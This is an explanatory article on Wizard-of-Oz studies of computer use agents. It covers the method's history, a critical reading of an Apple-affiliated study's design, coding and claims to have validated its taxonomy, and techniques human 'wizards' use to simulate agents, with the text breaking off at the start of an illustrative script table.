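# Wizard-of-Oz studies of computer use agents: how people react to normal, mistaken and risky task execution

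## What is a Wizard-of-Oz study, and why run one on a computer use agent?

A computer use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by clicking, typing and scrolling in the graphical interfaces of ordinary software. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person secretly does some or all of the work of a system that participants believe is automatic. Researchers use this method to study how people behave towards machines that do not exist yet, or that exist but cannot be made to misbehave at chosen moments.

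In one such study, a researcher in another room plays the part of the agent. The participant sits in front of a chat box and a holiday rental website, and types a request for a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog, from 1 to 3 September. The researcher reads the request and works through the site, while the participant sees the cursor move and a grey layer over the chat that shows the agent is running. The researcher then presses a shortcut key to post a chat message saying that the task is complete.

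*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions of this kind with 20 people, some on a rental site and some in an online shop. Three of the four authors work at Apple and the fourth at Carnegie Mellon University, hence the short name "the Apple study". Some tasks went well. In others, the researcher (the "wizard") deliberately got stuck, picked the wrong option without comment, or moved toward a payment or a customer-service chat, and then asked participants what they thought.

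### How the agent works, and where a person can step in

A real agent works in a loop. It takes in the screen, a model chooses an action, the software performs it, and the resulting screen becomes the next input. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of system into perception, exploration, planning and interaction. Perception turns the screen into something a language model can process, either a screenshot or the structured text from which the browser builds the page. Exploration gathers background knowledge, such as a record of earlier successful runs or an application's documentation. Planning breaks the request into steps and picks the next one, and interaction performs the click or keystroke.

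For the San Diego request, the model first receives the request and the rental site's front page, and outputs an instruction to click the destination field. On the second pass it receives the request again, the changed page and, in many designs, a list of the steps so far, and outputs the text "San Diego". Later passes add the dates, guests and dog in the same way, until the model outputs that the task is finished.

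The loop also explains the form that errors take. Tang and colleagues note that general-purpose models have trouble locating the exact element to click, particularly on crowded screens. If an agent clicks one square too far to the left in a calendar, the next screen still shows a normal booking page, and the agent may carry on. This is a silent error, because the run looks fine even though the dates are wrong. If the site has no option that matches the request, the agent may read the page, try something, and keep repeating this without end. Anyone watching can see that, so it counts as a visible failure.

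A user can get involved at several points in a task. Before the agent starts, the user words the request and, with some agents, edits a plan. The agent can also stop for a confirmation, a pause in which it asks the user's permission before carrying out an action it has chosen. While the agent runs, the user can intervene by interrupting it, correcting it, taking over the mouse for a while, or sending it back a step. When it has finished, the user can check the result. Cheng and colleagues found most of these controls in existing products or thought of them while reviewing those products, but their own mock agent offered only a button to interrupt it and the chat box for a new request.

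The user sees the agent's loop only as a moving cursor and perhaps a line of text, so a person can carry out the whole loop in the agent's place.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers were using hidden operators before the method was called Wizard of Oz. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace the idea to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the concept of a self-service airline ticket machine by having a human simulate it. In a better-known case at IBM, John Gould and two colleagues wanted to know whether people would have any use for a typewriter that took dictation, but no machine of the time could recognise speech well enough. Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, describe how people dictated into a microphone while a skilled typist in another room typed what they said. The words appeared one at a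 time on a screen in front of the speaker, who could erase the last word by saying "nuts".

Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, varied how good the simulated machine was. Some versions recognised only 1,000 words, some 5,000 and some any word, and in some the speaker had to pause between words. The results suggested that certain versions could be at least as good as handwriting or conventional dictation, even for first-time users. The vocabulary limits matter more here than the result, because they show Gould's group deliberately simulating an imperfect machine and controlling how imperfect it was. The Apple study does much the same with its loops and wrong dates.

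The name came from Johns Hopkins University, where J. F. Kelley was developing a calendar program that accepted typed English. In *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), Kelley calls his procedure the "OZ paradigm". Participants get the impression that a program understands them, while the experimenter intercepts their messages and supplies answers as needed. Kelley first simulated all the language processing. He then wrote a rough version from the sentences he had collected and let 15 people use it, stepping in whenever it failed and extending its dictionaries after each session. Once he hardly had to step in any more, he let six more people use the program without his help.

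In L. Frank Baum's story, the great wizard turns out to be a man working controls behind a curtain. Green and Wei-Haas report that someone at a graduate seminar asked Kelley what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter, and he replied that this was just what happened to Dorothy. Kelley's later essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* recalls that the experiment had a real curtain. It is less clear who had the idea first. Green and Wei-Haas think the most likely of several accounts is Gerald Weeks's. Weeks, then a research scientist at Johns Hopkins, traced the idea to work there in 1975 on the doctoral dissertation of Michael Kelly (not the Kelley of the calendar program), though nobody fully carried it out then. People called it the "experimenter in the loop technique".

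Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg made the fullest early argument for the method in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), which the Apple study cites. Working at Linköping University in Sweden, they simulated systems including a travel agency, a hi-fi shop and a wine adviser, all of which people consulted by typing. Their premise is that speakers adapt to whoever they are talking to, so recordings of two people in conversation are a poor guide to how someone will address a computer. Recordings of people using an existing program are not much better, because those users have already adapted their language to what the program can handle. Using a hidden human avoids both problems, because the participant believes the partner is a machine but the partner does not have the limits of current machines.

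### Why simulate an agent when working ones exist

Unlike Gould's group, which had no listening typewriter to test, Cheng and colleagues had plenty of agents to choose from. They reviewed nine, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use tool, and spent half an hour with each one they could install. They do not explain why they then had a person play the agent, but most of the reasons are easy to infer from the tasks they set.

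A researcher who wants to compare people's reactions to a silent error, such as the wrong dates, needs the same error in every session. A working agent would get the dates right for some participants, fail on something else for others, and now and then fail in a way nobody had planned for. The wizard selects the wrong dates because the script requires it. The script also required the visible failure on the rental site, where the "agent" went into a loop after a request for waterfront homes under $500 a night. Researchers have used wizards in this way before. Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers about their own studies, and two brought up simulating errors or poor performance. One described occasionally adding a misrecognition to make the participant recover from it.

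Working agents also vary from run to run. Language models usually produce their output with some randomness and live websites change, so two people who type the same sentence may watch quite different runs. A script for the wizard reduces this variation but can't eliminate it, because wizards vary too. Seven of the 20 interviewees named consistency as a problem, and one pointed out that an inconsistent wizard makes it hard to know which version of the interface a participant is responding to. A replay study is more consistent because everyone sees the same recorded or scripted run, but the agent can't respond freely to whatever the participant types.

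Risky actions are another reason to use a human operator. These actions have consequences outside the screen that are hard to undo. One rental task was to pay for the reservation, and one shopping task led to a chat with customer service. It would be hard to justify giving a working agent somebody's credit card at checkout just to see how people feel right before a payment, when a human operator can move the mouse to the last button and stop there.

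The remaining reason is the traditional one, to explore a design before anyone builds it, and 13 of the 20 interviewees said they used the method for this. An agent that asks a question at every ambiguous step, or that hands over the mouse and takes it back, takes months to build but can be acted out in an afternoon. Dahlbäck and colleagues warn that if people struggle with an existing system, the study amounts to little more than "a demonstration of the limitations of existing technology". That is a bit harsh for computer use agents, since users have to live with today's limitations, but it is true that such findings can become outdated. A complaint about one product's slowness or clumsiness may no longer apply after the next release, whereas people will probably still want to approve a payment before it happens.

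### What a simulated agent cannot show

A Wizard-of-Oz study provides evidence of what people expect of an agent, how they react when it does something odd, and when they interrupt it, but not of how often agents succeed. In the Apple study, certain tasks went wrong in every session because they were scripted to, so the share of failures doesn't measure an agent's reliability. Kelley measured success separately in his calendar project. His program responded correctly to between 86 and 97 percent of storage and retrieval requests, depending on how strictly one counts, and he took those figures only from the last six participants, after he had stopped intervening.

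The study also can't show how people react to an agent's real speed, because a person controls the cursor. Cheng and colleagues accept that issues with real model performance, latency (the delay before the system responds) and perception of the screen "may not fully manifest" in their study. Someone who has to wait between clicks may well look away, and so notice different things from someone who keeps watching. The researchers also chose the wizard's mistakes, and a model that misreads a page may make stranger ones.

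A less obvious limit is that the participants are acting too. They don't need a home in San Diego. Dahlbäck and colleagues point out that a person who only pretends to buy a holiday in Greece may not look through the alternatives as a real customer would, because finishing the task comes first. They argue that pretending does little harm when researchers study something people barely control, such as their use of pronouns, but that researchers should be cautious when they study people's goals and plans. This caution largely applies to the Apple study, because whether to let an agent pay is a deliberate decision, and presumably an easier one when participants aren't risking their own money.

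### What participants say and what they do

The Apple researchers asked participants to think aloud, saying whatever went through their minds as they used the system, and to focus on the interaction rather than the quality of the underlying model. Thinking aloud records moments of confusion or alarm that participants would leave out or tidy up in a questionnaire half an hour later. But people have to keep looking at a screen to comment on it, so the method may inflate how much attention they give the agent.

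The deception ends with a debriefing, a conversation after the session in which the researcher reveals what really happened and why. Cheng and colleagues introduced their system to participants as a basic browser agent that they had developed, then told them about the wizard in the debriefing. Dahlbäck and colleagues defend this kind of deception against critics who hold that researchers should not mislead people about whom they are talking to. They argue that people use language differently when they believe they are addressing a computer, and have little conscious control over how, so they cannot reproduce the behaviour by pretending. In their own debriefings, they asked whether participants had seen through the simulation and offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. They report that nobody complained, and suspect this was partly because nobody had been put in an embarrassing position.

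Much of what people say in such sessions concerns trust, which is easy to confuse with reliance. Trust is the belief that the agent will do what one wants. Reliance is acting on that belief, for instance by not checking the agent's work. A person can trust an agent and still read every line of a booking because it is expensive, or have serious doubts about the agent but let the wrong dates through because a meeting starts in two minutes.

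A remark such as "I'd be fine with it doing this" is evidence of trust, or at least of professed trust. To assess reliance, a researcher has to watch whether the participant looks at the dates before accepting them. The Apple study's recordings could in principle provide evidence of both, but the analysis was based on quotations, so its findings are stronger on what people believe and predict about themselves than on what they would leave unchecked. Participants generally agreed that in everyday use they would be unlikely to follow the agent in full detail. Someone who catches the wrong dates in a session, while talking a researcher through every click, might easily miss them at home.

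## How was the Apple study designed and analysed?

Cheng and colleagues worked in two phases. They first drew up a taxonomy of what designers of computer use agents have to consider, such as whether the agent shows a plan and when it asks for permission. They then ran the Wizard-of-Oz sessions, partly to check the taxonomy against what users said and partly to learn what users want when an agent works normally, makes mistakes or is about to do something risky. They also used the taxonomy to choose the session tasks and to label participants' remarks afterwards, which limits how well the sessions can test it.

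*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two phases and then a software tool for designing agents. Four of its five authors also wrote the main paper, and it adds a few details missing there, such as how long the sessions lasted.

### Building the taxonomy

The review covered nine agents announced in 2024 or 2025. They ran on desktop computers or in browsers, and two, UI-TARS and AutoGLM, also had phone versions. Liang and colleagues report eleven agents because they count the phone versions separately.

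The researchers took notes on demonstration videos and on the agents they could install, and sorted what they saw into five themes: user prompts, explainability, user control, signs that a task has ended, and task previews. Each theme included features from existing agents and some that the researchers had imagined but not found anywhere.

They then showed this draft to eight designers, engineers and researchers who worked on user experience or AI at a large technology company. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes and began with an agent the participant had used or seen demonstrated, to keep the conversation concrete. The interviewer then went through the themes on slides, with screenshots and video clips, and asked what was missing, how much each theme mattered and how each feature might affect users. In response, the team renamed, rearranged and added themes. The final taxonomy has four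 categories and 21 subcategories, and 9to5Mac's *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents* counts 55 example features under those subcategories.

The category "user query" covers how people tell the agent what to do. Users may dictate an action ("Click the back button") or state an intention ("I want to go back to the last page"), and a designer has to decide whether the agent should handle both. "Explainability of agent activities" covers how much of its work the agent shows, for example whether a record of its actions remains after the run for the user to review. "User control" covers interventions and confirmations, such as sending the agent back to an earlier step and letting it continue from there. The remaining category, "user mental model and expectations", covers what people believe the agent can do. For example, a designer has to decide how to tell users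 which other applications the agent can access.

Mental models don't appear among the five draft themes, so the team must have added that category during or after the interviews. It also has the least precedent in earlier research. Liang and colleagues compared the taxonomy with what researchers wrote about interface agents, the pre-language-model programs that operated software for users, and found that the other three categories largely match those older concerns. This match gives the taxonomy some outside support, but the support isn't independent, because the team knew this literature and drew on related guidelines when compiling the taxonomy.

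Cheng and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking the designs in their taxonomy or calling any of them good or bad, because they think the field is too young for firm guidelines. A designer can learn from the taxonomy that showing a plan is a choice to consider, but has to look elsewhere for evidence that a plan helps.

### Who took part and what happened in a session

The team recruited 20 people for the sessions through internal messaging channels at their company. They used a screening survey to select people who had seen a demonstration of, read about or used a computer use agent, so that everyone would start with a basic understanding. Fourteen were engineers, three were designers and three were product managers. Ten worked with the rental site and ten with the online shop. Each person received a $24 gift card for a session that Liang and colleagues said lasted 90 minutes. A research ethics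 committee and the company's legal counsel approved the procedure.

A video call connected the participant with the wizard in the other room. While the "agent" worked, an execution window showed the web page and the wizard's cursor. The greyed-out chat and an interrupt button appeared beside it. Pressing the button stopped the run and put the message "agent interrupted" into the chat.

This bare interface had no plan display, running explanation of the agent's actions or undo, although all three are in the taxonomy. When participants discussed those features, they were mostly imagining them or recalling them from other products. Their remarks about the moving cursor and the interrupt button are stronger evidence, because they had just used both.

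Each session began with a conversation about the participant's experience with agents and any problems or worries they had. The researcher then introduced the mock agent on a timer website, where a command such as "set a 15-minute timer" showed how it worked. Next, the participant did the tasks one by one on the rental or shopping site, thinking aloud as they worked and reflecting on the experience after each task. Before the debriefing, the researcher asked about the whole session and what features the participant would like to see.

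Asking for reflections after every task was sensible. After an hour and a half, a participant who has watched the agent fail twice may well remember earlier tasks differently because of those failures, and collecting comments immediately reduces this risk. Asking participants to focus on the interaction rather than the model's performance was less suited to the failure tasks. Someone given that instruction may complain less when the agent picks the wrong dates than they would at home.

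### The tasks

The researchers designed tasks around three conditions from their taxonomy (ambiguity, agent errors and high-impact actions) and added an ordinary success. They took the distinction between monetary and social risks from a study that two of them, Schoop and Nichols, had published with Zhuohao Zhang and others in 2025. Participants in the rental tasks used airbnb.com, and those in the shopping tasks used apple.com.

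| Condition | Rental site | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Find results for a trip to Springfield; there are several Springfields | Learn about Apple TV; several items go by that name |
| Correct run | Find a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog, 1 to 3 September | Buy an iPad for a niece who likes yellow; the smallest storage will do |
| Visible failure | Show only waterfront homes under $500 a night; the agent can't find a waterfront option and loops | Compare it with an iPad mini in the same colour; the agent can't find yellow and loops |
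| Silent error | Choose a home for 1 to 5 September; the agent selects the wrong dates | Choose a set of specifications; the agent selects the wrong option |
| Monetary risk | Pay for the reservation | No task |
| Social risk | No task | Contact customer service by chat |

The Springfield task can go wrong because the request is ambiguous. It seems clear to the participant, who has one town in mind, until the list of results shows several matches. The wizard's agent then has to guess or ask, and the researchers can find out which the participant would have preferred. The Apple TV task works similarly.

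The two error conditions are hard to compare because they differ in both the cause of the error and its visibility. In the loop tasks, the option that the participant asked for isn't available, so no agent could complete the request as worded, and the agent's mistake is not stopping to say so. In the wrong-dates task, the request is possible but the agent gets it wrong. Cheng and colleagues draw this distinction in their taxonomy, which separates an agent that fails to follow a command from one that follows it and runs into the limits of the interface. The loop is also visible, while the wrong dates are a silent error. If a participant minds the wrong dates more than the loop, that could be because the mistake was hidden or because it was avoidable.

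The number of tasks is also inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues write that each participant did six, and the companion paper and 9to5Mac's account give the same number. In the appendix, however, each scenario has only five. The rental tasks include a payment but no contact with another person, and the shopping tasks include contact but no payment. Six is most likely the number of conditions across the whole study, with each participant going through five of them. If so, ten people saw the agent about to make a payment, and a different ten saw it about to contact another person.

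### How 20 sessions became 612 quotes

The researchers recorded the sessions on video, transcribed them and kept the chat histories. They coded the material, which means they attached short labels to passages so that everything people said on one subject could be read together. They used provisional coding, which starts from a list of labels prepared in advance, and took the method from the 2015 edition of Johnny Saldaña's handbook *The Coding Manual for Qualitative Researchers*. Their starting labels were the taxonomy's 21 subcategories.

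Under this scheme, a remark about wanting to approve a purchase goes under "high impact scenarios", and one about wanting to see the cursor goes under "visibility of agent activities". Ruijia Cheng, the first author, coded all the transcripts and looked for remarks that needed a new subcategory. Cheng then grouped the remarks within each subcategory into themes, using new labels based on the remarks. The study's substantive findings come from these themes, since the taxonomy records that people talked about plans, for example, but not what they thought of them. The analysis produced 612 coded quotes, or about 31 per participant.

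Jenny Liang, the second author, then checked 103 of the quotes (16.8 percent). She took five at random from each of 20 subcategories and all three from the safety subcategory, which covers which requests an agent should refuse and how to protect it against misuse. Liang would have put 19 of the quotes in a different subcategory. The two authors discussed these and resolved 18 of them, and they judged one quote misclassified and corrected it.

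Liang reviewed the labels Cheng had assigned and disputed those for 19 of the 103 quotes. After the two discussed them, only one was counted as an error. The 19 disputes are better evidence of how clear the subcategories are, so a fairer summary is that the researchers agreed on about 82 percent of the sample before they talked. Even that agreement came from reviewing existing labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one alone. The discussion may have settled every dispute correctly, because many remarks could reasonably fit two subcategories. For example, a wish for a warning before a payment is about a high-impact action, but the taxonomy also has a subcategory called "risks". The researchers report no statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

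Even the 82 percent can't be applied to all 612 quotes, because taking five from each subcategory gives small subcategories the same weight as large ones. This sampling is useful for finding a badly defined subcategory, but not for estimating an overall error rate. Apart from the three safety quotes, the subcategories average about 30 quotes each, and some must be much larger than others.

This check also can't provide evidence of the taxonomy's coverage, although Cheng and colleagues present it that way. The sample contained only quotes that Cheng had already picked out of the transcripts and assigned to a subcategory. If Cheng passed over a remark because it fitted no subcategory, Liang could not have drawn it. To test coverage, Liang would have had to search some of the raw transcripts for remarks that the taxonomy didn't fit.

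### What "validated" can mean here

Cheng and colleagues say in their abstract that they used the findings "to validate the taxonomy", and in the results they describe all 21 subcategories as validated. This could easily look circular, because they made the taxonomy, used it to sort what people said, and then concluded that it fits what people said.

The procedure isn't circular in principle, though, because codes taken from a theory can test it as long as the data have a real chance of contradicting it. *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) describes a method from health research in which the analyst starts with categories from an existing theory in order to validate or extend that theory. In its made-up example, a researcher interviews terminally ill patients to see how well Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression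 and acceptance) describe what they go through. The researcher files each emotional reaction under one of the five stages if it fits and under a new label if it doesn't, then compares the two groups. If most of the reactions ended up under new labels, that would count against the theory.

In the Apple study, there was little chance of finding a remark that didn't fit the taxonomy, because some of its subcategories are very broad. "Contextual factors" covers the device, the user's goals and the user's state of mind, and "agent capability" covers the tasks, requests, controls and goals that the agent supports. It is hard to think of a remark about an agent that wouldn't fit one of these if read generously, whereas it is easy to name an emotion outside Kübler-Ross's five stages. The choice of tasks reduced the chance further, because the sessions were bound to produce quotes for the subcategories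 on ambiguity and errors when participants had just seen a list of Springfields or an agent stuck in a loop.

Hsieh and Shannon warn that researchers who start from a theory approach their data with a "strong bias", even if an informed one. They suggest that analysts who want to catch every instance of something mark all the relevant passages before applying any categories. Cheng seems to have applied the subcategories straight away. Someone who had helped create the existing 21 subcategories also searched for new ones.

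The researchers' own list of limitations is the best evidence that the test was weak. They name accessibility, such as the needs of blind users, as an important dimension that the taxonomy leaves out. The 20 sessions and 612 quotes had not led them to add a subcategory for it, so the test missed at least one gap that the team knew about, and there is no reason to think it is the only one. However, Cheng and colleagues say that they found no new subcategories "in this specific setup", and they don't claim that the taxonomy is exhaustive.

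The claim that users confirmed each subcategory as important is also somewhat overstated. The analysis collected reasons for finding a feature unimportant as well as reasons for finding it important, so a participant who saw no use for a plan still added a quote to the subcategory about plans. The study treats safety as validated based on three quotes. The low number doesn't show that users are indifferent to safety either, because none of the tasks involved a request that an agent should refuse.

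The sessions support a more modest claim, that the taxonomy is a workable vocabulary for discussing how agents should behave, which is largely what its makers say they want it to be. Every subcategory drew at least a few remarks from people using a simulated agent, and two researchers could sort most of those remarks the same way. The Apple study is easier to defend as exploration than as a test. Saldaña's handbook lists provisional coding under exploratory methods and has a separate entry for hypothesis coding.

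### Comparisons that the design rules out

It isn't possible to tell from the data whether people worry more about an agent that spends their money or one that contacts a stranger. According to the appendix, no participant faced both, and the two groups also used different websites and shopped for different things. Participants may also have been more familiar with one site's products, since people who work at the researchers' company presumably know Apple's products better than holiday homes. The quotations don't always match the speaker's task, either. Two of the people quoted on payments, P11 and P14, were in the shopping group, so they seem to have been talking about imagined payments rather than one they had just watched.

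The design also makes it hard to tell how much the risk itself changes people's reactions. The tasks build on each other and end with the payment. Nobody can pay for a reservation before choosing a home, and comparing "it" with an iPad mini makes sense only after an earlier task has introduced an iPad. Cheng and colleagues don't report randomising the order. If participants followed the order in the appendix, those on the rental site had already watched the agent get lost and then choose the wrong dates before it headed for the payment page, so they would have had reason to be wary. Some of the caution people expressed about payments may therefore have been caution about this particular agent. Separating the two would require a second group who reached the payment after watching the agent complete the earlier tasks correctly.

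The study also cannot show how much each kind of error reduces trust. The researchers gave participants no trust questionnaire, so they had no scores to compare before and after the loop, or between the loop and the wrong dates. They report that many people pressed the interrupt button, especially when the agent made mistakes or got stuck, but not how many people did so or how often. They could easily have counted the presses, because each one left an "agent interrupted" message in the chat histories they collected. They describe most of their findings with words such as "some" or "many", which could mean three people or twelve.

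They also don't report checking whether participants believed the agent was real, or whether anyone guessed before the debriefing that a colleague was controlling it. Participants who suspected this would have had less reason to fear an unwanted purchase, and there is no way to identify and exclude their sessions.

All participants used the same version of the mock agent, so the study did not compare designs. Two press reports missed this. heise online's *Apple Study* says that people prefer less powerful but transparent agents to powerful black-box systems, but no participant was given that choice. 9to5Mac says that the researchers could identify which current agents' designs meet users' expectations and which fall short. But the team examined current agents in the first phase, without end users, and the users in the second phase worked with the mock agent.

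The researchers answer most of these objections by saying that they never set out to measure such things. They describe the work as qualitative and exploratory, and say that they held back from claims about how agents should be designed. They suggest that others could take the findings as "directions for hypotheses" and test them in controlled experiments. Liang and colleagues say more bluntly that the results should be treated as hypotheses. This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing scales and counts, because 20 people talking at length can bring up reasons that a questionnaire would miss, and this doesn't require a random order. It is a weaker defence of the word "validate", which implies a test. Because the work is exploratory, a sentence such as "users want to confirm payments" should be read, for now, as something that several engineers, designers and product managers said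 during a session in which the agent had probably just made two mistakes.

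## How does a researcher pass for an agent?

A researcher who plays a computer use agent usually does the tasks too well to pass for one. The wizard in the Apple study could probably guess which Springfield a participant had in mind, and would not normally hunt for a waterfront option over and over. To seem like software, a wizard has to hold back common sense, and by about the same amount for every participant. The wizard also has to respond at a believable speed and make planned mistakes at set moments, while reading whatever the participant types.

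### Turvy, an agent with written limits

In one of the most careful early attempts, published in 1993, David Maulsby, Saul Greenberg and Richard Mander simulated something close to a computer use agent. The agent, called Turvy, would learn text-editing jobs by watching a person do them. The user edits one entry in a bibliography, perhaps explaining aloud, and Turvy then tries the next.

In *The Turvy Experience*, Maulsby gives several reasons for hiding a researcher behind a screen instead of writing the program. An earlier system, Metamouse, was too large and buggy to extend. The team couldn't build the speech recognition they wanted, and the design of the learning method was incomplete. They also wanted to set realistic limits on what the agent could learn without deciding in advance how people would teach it.

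A variety of people taught Turvy six tasks. The easiest was replacing underlining with italics, and the hardest was putting every author's given names after the surname. Participants could teach however they liked and make up their own spoken commands, but the wizard had to follow rules.

The team fixed those rules before the sessions. Turvy could recognise words, paragraphs, punctuation and formatting but nothing specific to bibliographies, so a user who wanted surnames had to convey a pattern such as "the word before the colon". It also recognised only keywords, so from "I want you to find surnames that come before a colon" it would pick up "find", "before" and "colon".

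Other rules covered how Turvy generalised from a single example. Suppose the user selects the surname "Agre". Two other words come before it, so a search for "a word" would stop too early. Turvy then looks at the text on either side, finds a colon and a change to italics, and settles on the pattern "word, colon, italics". If Turvy has searched three stretches of text between punctuation marks without finding a pattern that singles out the selection, it asks the user what to look for.

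Because nobody could work all this out live, the team went through the six tasks by hand, applied the rules to the entries in a fixed order, and scripted Turvy's responses to the examples and to certain spoken hints.

Maulsby prints part of a session with a user, Kate, who wanted a heading above each entry with the author's surname and the last two digits of the year. She copied "Agre" and typed "88". The wizard found the surname in the next entry but proposed typing "88" again, because the rules treated typed text with no visible source as a constant. Kate objected that she meant the last two digits at the end, and the wizard asked her to show it. When an entry had several authors and Kate asked for "the last name of the first author", the wizard replied that Turvy didn't understand. The wizard presumably did understand, so staying in role must take some discipline.

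The wizard once made Turvy even less intelligent than the rules required. For the name "van Lehn", Kate said that "in this case" she wanted the last two words. Turvy could have taken "case" as a hint about lower-case letters, which would have explained the example, but the wizard ignored the hint and asked more questions. Maulsby acknowledges that the wizard could make Turvy "a little extra stupid" if that produced more data. This is reasonable when the aim is to collect ways of teaching. In a study of how people react to errors, it would be a flaw, because the wizard would be choosing which participants met a duller agent.

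Participants settled on much the same commands and wording, largely by copying how Turvy spoke. Some chatted to it, while others worked quietly. Participants became confused when Turvy asked them to point at the feature that mattered, and did better when it asked them to describe it. It was most effective for Turvy to guess, because they almost always replied with the correct feature, even if Turvy hadn't mentioned it.

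*Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992), the University of Calgary report on the study, recommends basing the agent's behaviour and dialogue on formal models. It says that experience of building a similar system greatly improves the simulation, and that studying what people say to the agent leads directly to a system that can be built. According to the report, qualitative data are better for broad questions, while numbers help with detailed ones and with checking the researchers' account. It adds that designers gain a great deal from playing the wizard themselves, since they run into the users' problems at first hand.

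### Keeping the wizard blind

A designer who plays the agent also has the strongest interest in the design succeeding, and may help some participants a little more without noticing. One remedy is to hire wizards who don't know which condition a participant is in.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how the description of a chatbot affects people's opinion of it. Participants planned a trip from Montreal by text chat with a travel "bot", played by one of five customer-support workers hired through the freelance site Upwork. Before the chat, one sentence told participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group got no description. The workers never knew which description a participant had read, and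 the researchers randomly reassigned each worker to a condition for every new participant.

The wizards practised with the researchers and received feedback on trial conversations. They kept an emotionally neutral tone, used template replies for common exchanges, and listed all matching hotels in the order they appeared in a small database. If a participant asked about anything outside the database, the wizards replied that they didn't have that information. The database limited what the wizards could know, as the inference rules had limited Turvy, but it was far easier to follow than those rules.

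In the first experiment, with 140 participants, people were more willing to keep using the bot when its description suggested low competence. Their average rating was 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42 for the executive and professional descriptions. Without blinding, the wizards might have caused this difference by being more patient with people who expected a toddler. Random assignment also meant that an unusually quick or friendly wizard couldn't skew the results towards one description.

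A wizard who plays a computer use agent can be only partly blind, because a wizard who deliberately selects the wrong dates knows they are wrong. But the wizard doesn't need to know what the participant has heard about the agent, which version of the chat window the participant sees, or what the researchers hope to find. In the Apple study, every participant used the same version, so the researchers' expectations were almost the only thing to conceal from the wizard.

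### Speed and workload

Nine of the 20 researchers interviewed by Schlögl and colleagues mentioned delay, making it the most commonly raised problem. Their remarks suggest that the delay came from typing, having too much information to follow at once, and a lack of training. One said that wizards had received no specific training, only some pilot sessions.

Prepared replies save typing but don't necessarily make a wizard respond quickly. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026), five novice wizards discussed ethical dilemmas with 25 people through a robot head. In the most restricted setup, the wizards read an automatic transcript of the participant's speech and pressed buttons to play prewritten replies. A second setup added live sound. In the third, the wizards wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely in their own voices. The restricted setup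 produced the longest silences. The headset setup produced the best-connected conversation and users preferred it, but it was the most demanding for the wizards, even though all five had experience of performing.

The trade-off is easier for a computer use agent. Miniota and colleagues note that people in everyday conversation typically respond within about 200 milliseconds, but people are used to software taking a few seconds before its next click. A wizard can use that pause to read the screen, as long as it stays the same length when a request is difficult.

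Giving the delay a believable cause also helps. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mechanical designers created an engine bracket in a design program, most of them with help from a simulated voice agent. The wizard watched the designer's screen, listened to them think aloud, and typed messages that a speech program read aloud in a synthetic voice. While typing, the wizard could play a sound to indicate that the agent was processing.

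Gmeiner and colleagues also prepared some of the agent's more elaborate contributions in advance. One version of the agent could share a planning document, or a drawing board that already showed the bracket from the side and from above. The wizard could also mark areas of the designer's screen by hand to show what the agent was talking about. The wizard had written guidelines to look for settings that contradicted the design brief, and to pay attention when designers hesitated or moved on to a new part of the task. The wizard chose the exact wording and timing.

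Designers with an agent produced more feasible brackets than those without one, which shows that such help can be useful. However, the help came from people who knew the program well. In two of the three agent versions, the wizard was the study's first author, sometimes with a colleague advising, so the wizard was neither blind nor limited to what current software could detect.

Dividing the work between people is an older remedy. Schlögl and colleagues describe NEIMO, a platform from the 1990s that supported several wizards. One could, for instance, interpret input and produce output while another handled the task itself. With a computer use agent, one person could control the cursor while a second answered the chat and kept the log. The two would need to rehearse to keep their work consistent, because the participant would see a single agent.

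### Wizards who edit a model's drafts

A language model can draft some of the researcher's messages. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, studied an assistant that offers help without being asked. Fourteen people explored a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. They believed an AI assistant was following along, but a researcher was watching and sending messages through the video call's chat. The researcher wrote some messages from scratch and edited GPT-4o drafts for others, checking them before sending.

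When one participant misread a chart as showing that 70 percent of incidents involved Black people, the wizard pointed out that the figure was 35 percent. Drafting such messages with a model may help them sound like software, and checking the drafts keeps out the model's errors. But the agent's style can become uneven if the wizard mixes edited drafts with their own sentences.

The wizard also decided when to speak, which was harder. Participants responded positively to 38 of the wizard's 70 unprompted contributions, but a model with the same information might have spoken at quite different moments. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the sessions to find useful kinds of help, without treating the wizard's choices as correct.

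Following Dow and others, Schlögl and colleagues describe a wizard who starts as a "controller" who simulates everything, becomes a "moderator" who approves what the technology produces, and ends as a "supervisor" who overrides it only when necessary. Khan's wizard acted as a moderator for the drafted messages. A supervisor would suit studies of computer use agents well, because a real agent could do the ordinary clicking while a person intervened only to produce the planned error. But the agent would also make unplanned errors, which the supervisor would have to correct without the participant noticing.

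### Making a mistake on purpose

One of Schlögl's interviewees proposed having the software introduce errors and delays so that the wizard could concentrate on a single well-defined task. Schlögl and colleagues cite Gould's listening typewriter as one example of software altering a wizard's output to introduce errors. This is harder with a computer use agent because each click changes the page that the next click depends on. The alternative is to give the wizard a detailed script.

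The script below is an illustration and does not come from the Apple study. It covers the wrong-dates task, where the request is for a home from 1 to 5 September. The mistake should be plausible for an agent, so the wizard clicks the square to the left of the correct departure date.

| Seconds after the request | What the wizard does | What the participant can see |
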